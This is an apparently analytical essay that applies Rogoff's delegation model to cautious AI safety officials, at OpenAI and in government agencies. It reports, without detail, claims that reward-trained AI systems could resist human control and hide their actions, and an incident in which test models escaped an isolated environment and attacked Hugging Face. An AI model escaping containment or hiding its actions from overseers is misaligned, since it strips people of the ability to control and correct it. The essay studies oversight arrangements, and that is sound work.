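A government that gives in to inflation suffers for it because wage setters anticipate the inflation, but a developer that releases a dangerous model earns the revenue while most of the harm falls on other people. The developer's leaders therefore need some further reason to want an official who will stop them.

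Suppose each new model is worth 10 to a developer, and one model in four has a serious flaw that tests reveal before release. Releasing a flawed model causes harm of 30, but the developer's leaders count only 6 of it. They promise to hold flawed models back, yet once they have one, they gain 10 − 6 = 4 by releasing it. An official who gives the harm twice the weight the leaders do counts it as 12, which exceeds the model's value of 10, and refuses to release it. Regulators can instead require a licence, which always stops flawed models but costs the developer 3 per model.

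| Safety official | Licence required | Average value to the developer | Average value to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | No | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Like-minded | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cautious | No | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cautious | Yes | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Regulators who want the best result for everyone will require a licence only if the official is like-minded. The developer then gets 7.5 by appointing a cautious official and 4.5 by appointing a like-minded one. This is Rogoff's mechanism, with regulators in the place of wage setters. But if regulators never require a licence, the developer loses 1 by appointing the cautious official, and if they always require one, the appointment makes no difference.

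The developer does best if regulators mistake a like-minded official for a cautious one. It then gets 8.5, while everyone together gets only 2.5. In this example, regulators should waive the licence only if they are more than 40 percent sure that the official is cautious.

### Why OpenAI's foundation chose Christiano

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it said its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". It described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and as someone who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. So the foundation presented his disagreement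 with the industry as a qualification for the post, which few principals do so openly.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He called these subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves. Each improvement would then produce better researchers, and within six months the field might make more progress in algorithms than in almost a decade before. Meanwhile, developers train their systems to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to resist human control and hide what they are doing.

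He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it did what the situation required.

By November his estimate was higher. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. In a lecture in Toronto, he had given a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI would leave people dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage, according to Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*.

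The three figures are answers to different questions, so they aren't directly comparable, but some of the rise seems to be a real change of view. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

Christiano disagrees with much of the industry about how likely a disaster is, whereas Rogoff's banker differs from the government only in the weight he puts on inflation. This distinction may not matter in any single vote, because an official who thinks a disaster is four times as likely acts like one who thinks it equally likely but gives it four times the weight. It matters a good deal over time, because Christiano's estimate can change, which makes his decisions harder for outsiders to predict. The estimate roughly doubled in two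 months, and it would presumably fall again if alignment research went well. He may also give the harm more weight. What counts as an "acceptable" risk depends on that weight, but he gives no number for it in his statement.

It is also unclear how much Christiano disagrees with the people he is supposed to restrain. He wrote that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI share his concern about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and he recommended an essay on the subject by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down. If they all hold similar beliefs, Christiano differs mainly in that he doesn't run the products or answer to investors, which makes him closer to the untempted banker than to Rogoff's strict one.

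### One vote on a committee

When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August and became chair in September, when Altman left. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI addressed the safety concerns.

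The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, made the committee's authority one of their conditions. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee under the foundation, outside the company, and gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases.

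Another condition requires the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests. In terms of the small model, this is an attempt to set the temptation k to zero by law. But nobody can observe whether a director has stopped thinking about the share price, so it still matters who the directors are.

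Christiano's formal influence is modest. He has a vote on the foundation's board and on the committee, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, where he can listen to discussions of budgets and training plans.

On a committee that decides by simple majority, the median member's view prevails. Suppose four members would halt a release if they thought the risk of disaster exceeded 1, 2, 4 and 6 percent respectively. Halting takes three votes, so the committee acts only when the risk passes 4 percent. If a fifth member joins who would halt at 0.5 percent, three members will vote to halt once the risk passes 2 percent, half the previous threshold. A newcomer who would halt at 1.9 percent would have the same effect, so being more cautious than that does not change the vote.

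A committee member can also have influence without winning votes. In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release. But in May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not pushed back. He added that many other releases were delayed because the committee asked for more information before its final review. A member who knows which data to ask for may be able to cause such delays without a majority. Christiano also has to persuade colleagues who are probably less worried than he is. In Che and Kartik's model, this difference of opinion gives an adviser a reason to look harder for evidence, but also a reason to withhold evidence against their own view.

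The absence of pushback could mean either that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks only for delays the company can easily accept, just as Lohmann's banker always concedes enough to avoid a veto.

The committee's clearest power also comes late in the process. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the chronology in Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 AI agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible.

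OpenAI had not released these models, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee's right of approval may cover such tests, but that depends on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had staff of their own.

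In late September, nineteen days after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. Christiano may not have influenced the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. Staff may have anticipated an objection from the committee, or the summer's events may have alarmed them enough to act on their own.

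### Who pays when a board says no

OpenAI's history shows how disruptive it can be to use a formal power. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. He told Farnam Street that a group met at Altman's house the next morning to design a backup company called Phoenix. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal but publicly expressed regret.

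Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were off the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, later served on the safety committee.

People still dispute why the board dismissed Altman. Many outsiders thought the dismissal was a fight over safety, but a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, report that the directors pressed Altman after the firing to acknowledge a pattern of deception. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a cautious board vetoes a dangerous product.

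The OpenAI episode is better evidence about who can punish whom. Lohmann expects the audience to protect the institution, but at OpenAI the audience that mattered was employees and investors, and they punished the overseers. The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but three directors lost their seats after using it, while Altman's side lost very little by getting the decision reversed. A committee that halted a major release against the wishes of staff could be punished in the same way. If the staff were already worried, as they seem to have been in September 2026, the committee would risk much less by ordering a halt.

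The agreement with California changes this somewhat. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before any material change in the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. But replacing a member isn't obviously a change in the committee's authority, so the foundation could probably drop Christiano without giving that notice, as long as some other director sat only on the foundation's board. His protection comes mostly from his reputation. He talks to journalists and the public about the risk as he sees it, and a company that removed him would have to explain why.

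### Officers, trustees and councils elsewhere

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in late 2025, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They shared these decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Jared Kaplan was a co-founder and the chief science officer when he took the post in 2024, which makes him closer to a like-minded delegate than to a cautious one.

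The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose directors, eventually a majority of the board, but don't veto models. In Anthropic's original 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The deterrents to an override were therefore the difficulty of assembling that majority and how bad it would look.

Under its framework as of early 2025, Google DeepMind sent plans for dealing with dangerous models to internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of these councils, the AGI Safety Council. The council members are insiders, and Google could presumably overrule or replace them without the public hearing of it.

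Besides the committee, OpenAI also has a body of this kind, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

| Body | Who fills it | What it can do | Who outside management would learn of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the controlling foundation | Halt a release | State attorneys general, if its authority changes |
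| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | Recommend safeguards | The committee |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025) | A member of staff | Approve or refuse jointly with the chief executive | The board and the trust |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023 design) | Trustees without a financial stake | Choose directors | Shareholders, if they vote to change it |
| Google DeepMind's councils (early 2025) | Company insiders | Review and approve plans | Probably nobody |

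Of these bodies, only the OpenAI committee can stop a release without the agreement of the company's managers and has a public authority watching over its powers. These arrangements would help a cautious member act on that caution, but they do not make the members cautious.

### Who changes their behaviour because of the appointment?

A developer has no wage setters in Rogoff's sense, but regulators, employees, customers and rivals might all respond to a cautious official.

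Regulators have responded to the arrangement at OpenAI at least once, when the two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in return for the committee's powers. The chair's identity evidently mattered, since Kolter is the only person named prominently in the memorandum apart from California's attorney general. But in Rogoff's model, wage setters make their concession after they know who the central banker is, whereas the attorneys general made theirs almost a year before Christiano arrived.

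They also hadn't asked for anyone like him. The memorandum required a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, and a like-minded person would have satisfied it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, counts two such directors out of eleven. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. That explains the timing better than the choice, since OpenAI could have met the deadline with someone who wouldn't tell the public they might be dead within a year.

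Other rules apply no matter who holds the post or sits on the committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and the company can face penalties under the California law for breaking the framework. Rogoff's mechanism would work here only if a regulator inspected less, or a legislature required less, because it trusted the people in charge.

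Employees are the most likely to respond to a cautious official. Safety researchers can leave for another company or speak to the press, and some may stay if they expect someone to act on their warnings. In Bubb and Warren's model, an agency searches harder for problems when it expects the reviewer to want a rule close to its own, and the same could be true of the people who test models. An engineer who expects awkward questions from the committee may also gather evidence before starting a risky run. This would closely parallel the behavior of wage setters, because the official's character would change decisions the official never reviewed.

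The appointment could also make other staff less careful. Pernell and colleagues suspected that bank traders policed themselves less once their bank had a risk officer, and engineers might similarly leave worrying about safety to the committee. OpenAI's workforce also includes many people who don't work on safety, and in 2023 almost everyone sided with the chief executive. Comparing the number of internal problem reports before and after the appointment would help show which effect is stronger, though the summer's attack would probably have raised the number anyway.

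Customers have less reason to care. A business that pays for a model wants it to be reliable and cheap, and can judge most of that by using it. The catastrophes that worry Christiano would harm everybody, so a customer gains little by choosing the developer that guards against them, and a halted release would leave it without a product. Customers also have some influence over developers. The two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

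Whether rivals answer one developer's restraint with their own depends on why they are racing. If developers mainly race to win customers, a delay at OpenAI gives Anthropic or Google a chance to gain them, just as a firm that cuts its output lets a competitor expand. If they race mainly because each fears what the other is about to release, a developer that visibly holds back makes it safer for the others to do the same. Christiano seems to think some cooperation is possible. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, though he admitted that few people share his view.

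A rival can respond only to restraint it knows about, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. The public learned of its two formal delays through a lawsuit, and still doesn't know which models they concerned or why the committee asked for them. Secret vetoes might prevent harm from OpenAI's models, but they can't reassure Anthropic. Christiano wants developers to share evidence about their risks and safeguards openly, partly as groundwork for common standards.

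### If nobody responds

If none of these groups responds, Rogoff's case for the appointment no longer holds. In the table of licences, the developer with no licence to avoid is worse off by 1 for having a cautious official. Two other reasons to make the appointment remain.

A sceptical safety official may find out more than one who shares the developer's leaning towards release. Ilinov and colleagues argue for appointing an expert who is less sure than the principal about the course the principal leans towards. This benefit doesn't depend on outsiders, but the expert needs time and access to investigate, which part-time directors without staff may lack.

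The other reason is that the principal is the foundation, which appointed Christiano and has a legal duty to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. In the example, a foundation that took this duty seriously would count the full harm of 30, while the company's leaders count only 6. It would want an official who also counted 30. That official would be more cautious than the company's leaders but no more cautious than the foundation, which would gain from the appointment even if nobody else noticed it. The average value to everyone rises from 2.5 to 7.5 with no change in what regulators do.

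On this view, Christiano's appointment is an ordinary application of the ally principle, and it guards against the company's managers ignoring harm to others. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If they think as company directors even when they meet as the foundation, the principal counts 6 after all and has no motive to appoint a cautious official unless somebody outside is watching.

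### Restraint, reassurance and the cost of delay

People who think such officials provide real restraint can cite the committee's delays of at least two models and its legal powers, which don't depend on the company's thresholds. Not For Private Gain regarded the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, partly because the foundation can halt a release.

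Sceptics worry that the appointment will make outsiders relax too soon. In the example, regulators who wrongly believe the official is cautious skip the licence, and everyone together loses 2. The same problem arises, less severely, when the official really is cautious but the rest of the committee can outvote them. Wilkins also complains that Christiano undermines his own warnings by keeping the seat. If Christiano resigned, however, the committee would presumably become less cautious, so staying is consistent with his beliefs as long as he has some influence there.

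Christiano is an awkward choice for a company that wants to calm regulators. His statement said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour it can verify from outside. He also wrote that reaching an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. A lawmaker who listened to him would probably regulate more. The people at risk of false reassurance are those who notice only that someone known for worrying about AI has joined the board.

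Caution can also do harm directly. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, and patients or researchers may miss out on benefits each month that a useful system is withheld. An official who thinks mainly about the harm from releasing a model may accept too much of this loss, as Rogoff feared a central bank would in wartime. If a less careful rival takes the lead during the delay, the risk that the official meant to reduce may even increase.

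Christiano worries about a version of this problem. He told Patel that developers' security is weak, and that if one of them built a very powerful system and delayed it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. An adversary could then carry on while the developer waited. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, before such a system exists, and to spend the time on security, work he thinks would take months and possibly a year. A committee that acts only when a model is ready for release would, by his reasoning, step in when waiting is most dangerous. To act earlier, it would have to use its less clearly defined right of approval over the company's security and training.

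## Cautious safety officials in government

Governments face the same choice of delegate, and they fit Rogoff's model better than developers do. A government has to answer to many of the people a dangerous model would harm, much as it has to answer to people harmed by inflation.

Governments still have reasons to be lax. New models bring investment and tax revenue. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to armies and spy agencies, and a government may fear that delaying it would let a rival state get one first. Developers can afford to lobby hard and can threaten to build elsewhere. Politicians may also welcome investment before the next election and worry less about a disaster that might come after it.

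However, a government that rejects strict rules isn't necessarily giving in to temptation. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the pact. If the president believes that rules would do more harm than good, his policy is consistent over time, and he has no reason to appoint an official who disagrees. The case for a cautious official applies to governments that want to stop dangerous models but expect to relent when one is ready.

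### Developers as wage setters

Suppose a new model is worth 10 to a country, and the developer earns 5 of that. Safeguards cost the developer 2 if it builds them in from the start, and it can't add them later. Releasing the model without them causes harm of 6.

The government announces that it will block any model without safeguards. If the developer builds one anyway, the government gets 0 by blocking it and 10 − 6 = 4 by allowing it, so it allows the model. The developer expects this, so it skips the safeguards and keeps 5 instead of 3. The country gets 4 when it could have had 8.

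An official who gives the harm double weight counts it as 12, which exceeds the benefit of 10, and blocks the model. A developer who knows this builds the safeguards, and the country gets 8. Developers play the role of Rogoff's wage setters because they decide how much to spend on safety and security long before they apply for approval.

The appointment can also backfire. If the safeguards cost 6, the developer would lose money by building them, so it builds no model. The country then gets 0 instead of 4, and the developer may move to a country with a more relaxed official.

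People who trust the official might respond too, for instance by using AI more readily or demanding fewer outright bans. The public's response is harder to predict than a developer's because few people know who runs a safety agency.

### Why an adviser is not enough

If the same cautious official can only give advice, the developer responds to the minister's preferences rather than the official's, so it skips the safeguards. The official recommends blocking the unsafe model, but the minister compares 10 with 6 and allows the sale, and the country gets 4 again. Rogoff's banker changes wages because the banker sets inflation, and an adviser with the same preferences but no vote would not change them.

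An adviser can still help by telling the minister something new. If the minister thinks the harm is 6 and the adviser finds that it is 15, the minister will block the model without being any more cautious.

Publishing advice can also make it binding in practice. If the minister would lose more than 4 in embarrassment or votes by ignoring a public warning, the minister will follow it, and developers will expect that. So the freedom to publish gives an adviser some of the protection that a penalty for overrides gives a central banker.

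### The bodies that exist now

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute, where Christiano once worked, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's tasks, which include evaluating models under voluntary agreements with developers, helping to write voluntary standards and being the industry's main contact in government, but not blocking releases.

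Since then the administration has changed the centre's leadership, name and reporting lines with little difficulty. It hired Collin Burns as director in April 2026 and removed him within days. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since Fall left.

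The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". In October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

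The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress asked why in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Lohmann would call them an audience, but there is little sign that they have imposed any consequences on the administration. ABC News reports a more favourable view, that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and funding. That may be right, since an adviser's influence depends on access, but if only the president sees the centre's findings, the centre can't make it embarrassing to ignore them.

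In June a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake the centre by announcement. It probably wouldn't protect the director from dismissal, because the Supreme Court's June rulings left the Federal Reserve as the only clear exception to the president's power to dismiss senior officials.

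The US government has stopped models without relying on the centre. Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models after an export-control order on June 12, 2026 (Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

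An executive order of the same month asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Such an official is presumably cautious about cyberweapons in enemy hands, but may be much less cautious about a model that would help the agency's work.

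Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget about eight times the American centre's. The British government created it in 2023 inside what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and said at the time that it would not be a regulator. It tests models that developers share with it and publishes research, but it has no power to block a release. The government did not need an act of Parliament to create it, and in February 2025 a minister changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus.

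The European Commission, the European Union's executive, set up its AI Office with a January 2024 decision. The office is part of a Commission department, and the Commission appoints its director. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate the most capable models from August 2026, demand safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

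| Body | Who appoints its head | Can it block a model? | What it takes to overrule, reorganize or close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | The Commerce Department, without a Senate vote | No | A decision by the commerce secretary or the president |
| UK AI Security Institute | The department it belongs to | No | A decision by ministers |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission can, using the office's evidence | A Commission decision for the office, but new EU legislation to remove the power |

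The European arrangement comes closest to Rogoff's because the power exists in law and developers have to plan for it. But the officials who examine the models work for commissioners who must consider Europe's growth and its relations with Washington. A cautious director could lose an argument inside the Commission without anyone outside finding out.

### Asking a judge to block a model

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's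 control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible. After safety advocates objected, the company said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

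Federal judges have some of the qualities that Rogoff wanted in a delegate. They gain nothing from a boom in AI investment, and a president can dismiss almost any regulator but not a federal judge, who serves for life. The June export order shows why a developer might want this protection. Even Hashim, who thinks the bill is far too weak, describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

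But a judge has to apply the legal standard, and "imminent risk" is a demanding one. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 and a disaster would do harm of 1,000. A government that weighs benefit and harm equally would block the model if the chance of disaster exceeded 1 percent, and an official who gives harm double weight would block it above 0.5 percent. If courts took "imminent risk" to mean a chance of at least 10 percent, a model with a 5 percent chance of disaster would go on sale, with an expected harm of 50 against a benefit of 10. Nobody knows what figure courts would use, but any figure above 1 percent would make the court less cautious than the government in this example, however careful the judge.

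The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A defender could reply that the court has already counted that harm by finding a risk of the required size, but considering the harm of blocking can still only help the developer.

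The government's temptation remains under this arrangement because the Commerce Department decides whether to go to court. A secretary who would rather not fight the industry can choose not to file a case. The evaluators must report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours, but the public may never learn of a case the department declines to bring. Lohmann's audience punishes governments for visible acts, such as dismissing a central banker, and could not punish a decision it never learned about.

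The alternative is to require developers to get approval before release from a regulator whose head is more cautious than the government. Political leaders could overrule the regulator, but only by publishing an order with their reasons. Similarly, Britain's Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it.

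In the earlier example, the government would gain 4 by overruling the official to release a model without safeguards. If it would lose 7 by publishing the order, it lets the decision stand, and developers build the safeguards. Now suppose that attackers have found a flaw in hospital software and that an unfinished model could repair it. Releasing the model would bring a benefit of 30 and cause harm of 20. The official counts the harm as 40 and refuses. The government would gain 10 from the release, which is more than the 7 it would lose by publishing the order, so it overrules the official. Unlike an interest rate, an approval can't be adjusted in small steps, so an open override is more likely here than in Lohmann's model, unless the official gives way first.

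| | Draft bill | Cautious regulator with an open override |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The Commerce Department, by going to court | The developer, by applying for approval |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model goes on sale | The model waits |
| How political leaders can give in | By not going to court | By publishing an order |
| Who protects a developer from an unfair block | A judge | Nobody, unless the developer can appeal |
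| How the safety standard can change | Congress passes a new law | The regulator revises it within its mandate |

The regulator has drawbacks that the table understates. Waiting for approval delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and a president who finds an open order embarrassing might dismiss the regulator and appoint a friendlier one. Congress could address the first problem by setting a deadline for decisions. The second is harder to fix under current American law, though a dismissal straight after a refusal would at least attract press coverage. Congress could also give developers the right to appeal to a court, so that a judge could still protect them from a hostile administration.

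A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's draft also relies on outside evaluators, but it lets evaluators certify themselves and lets companies pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Developers would then choose their own delegate, with little reason to choose a strict one. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

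### When another state is racing

A government that appoints a cautious official also has to consider other governments. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back a powerful model until it is safe or rush it out. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both rush, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The result depends on what a state gets by rushing alone. In both cases below, the two governments would rush if neither appointed a cautious official.

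| Why the states are racing | Value of rushing alone | Rival's best reply to restraint | Result for a state whose official is known to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win a lasting lead | 4 | Rush | 0, down from 1 |
| For fear of the other's model | 2 | Hold back | 3, up from 1 |

In the first case, competition pushes both states to choose less cautious delegates, much as it leads voters in some models of environmental treaties to choose negotiators who care less about pollution than they do. Similarly, the American centre's mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

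In the second case, a cautious official helps if the rival can see the appointment and believes the official will hold back. Suppose the rival thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of that. It expects a payoff of 0.9 from holding back and 1.3 from rushing, so it rushes, and the cautious state gets 0. The rival will hold back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the official will too. Classified standards, unpublished evaluations, and a record of replacing directors every few months make it difficult for the rival to be that sure.

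An official could help even in the first case if given a conditional mandate to hold back as long as the rival does and rush as soon as the rival rushes. If the official can react before the rival gains an advantage, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 1 by rushing, so it holds back. This official is still more cautious than the government, which would rush to get 4 if it saw the rival holding back. But the arrangement depends on each state quickly seeing what the other is doing, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

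It is hard to know which case describes the United States and China. Each country's leaders may both want a lead and fear the other's, and they have reasons to exaggerate the fear. The European Union faces a milder version of the problem because its rules apply to any model on its market, including American and Chinese ones. Strict rules therefore don't put European developers at a special disadvantage in that market, though foreign developers can keep a model out of Europe in response.

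### The democratic objection

Even if a cautious official would make a country safer, voters may reasonably ask why someone they can't remove should decide. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examines this problem in *Unelected Power* (2018). He accepts that elected politicians may hand a decision to an independent agency, but only if they can state a clear goal, the public's preferences about it are fairly settled, and the government has trouble keeping its own commitments. The agency also shouldn't have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

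A central bank with an inflation target comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. An AI safety regulator might meet the commitment condition but would struggle with the others. There is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, and most people have thought about it only recently. Holding back a model can also make one company poorer and another richer, or affect who can defend themselves against a cyberattack.

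Rogoff's argument strengthens the objection. He recommends choosing the official precisely because the official's preferences differ from the public's, so voters may well side with the government in any dispute over a particular model.

The usual reply is that elected bodies design the whole arrangement. A legislature can define the harms that count, set the official's term and say how political leaders may overrule a decision. Debelle and Fischer argued similarly that central banks should be free to choose how to reach a goal but not the goal itself. Voters don't have to share the official's preferences to want the appointment. In the first example, the country gets 8 instead of 4, measured by its own preferences, because developers build the safeguards. If voters change their minds, they can elect a government that will use the override or change the law.

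This reply works better when the official and the public differ in values than when they differ in beliefs. Suppose voters think a model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the official thinks it is 5 percent. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and the model would bring 10 units of benefit, the official blocks it and the voters would release it. If the voters are right, they lose a useful model, and the official hasn't protected them from their own temptation. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and requiring the official to publish risk estimates that other experts could challenge.

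The reply also assumes that the politicians who write the mandate are more far-sighted than those who will later want to break it, but they may be the same people. If they care mainly about re-election, they might choose the wrong safety regulator, as the government in Dziuda and Pflueger's model may choose the wrong central banker.

In some countries the public may be more worried about AI than its leaders are. A cautious official would then be closer to the voters' views than the elected government is. If the voters are treated as the principal, the ordinary preference for a like-minded delegate would support appointing that official. Elections may not close this gap, because people also vote on many other issues. But general worry about AI is weak evidence of what voters would accept in a particular case. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may still be angry when a regulator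 withholds a model that could help treat their illness.
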